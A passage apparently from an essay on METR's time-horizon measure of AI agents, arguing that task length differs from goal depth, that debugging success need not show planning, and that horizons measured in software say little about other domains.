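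Task length is different from goal depth, too. Solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems in order would be a goal of depth 1,000, but METR counts it as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could divide the work. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. This is closer to the kind of goal that might force an agent to plan, because its parts interact. Successful agents probably keep track of their earlier repairs, but they could do that with a written log, so their success doesn't show that they plan.

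Finally, a horizon applies only to the kind of task METR measured. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work, and has found that agents do worse on messier tasks than on cleanly specified ones. So even if a 12-hour horizon in software implies that an agent has a good model of software, it gives little reason to expect an equally good model of anything else.
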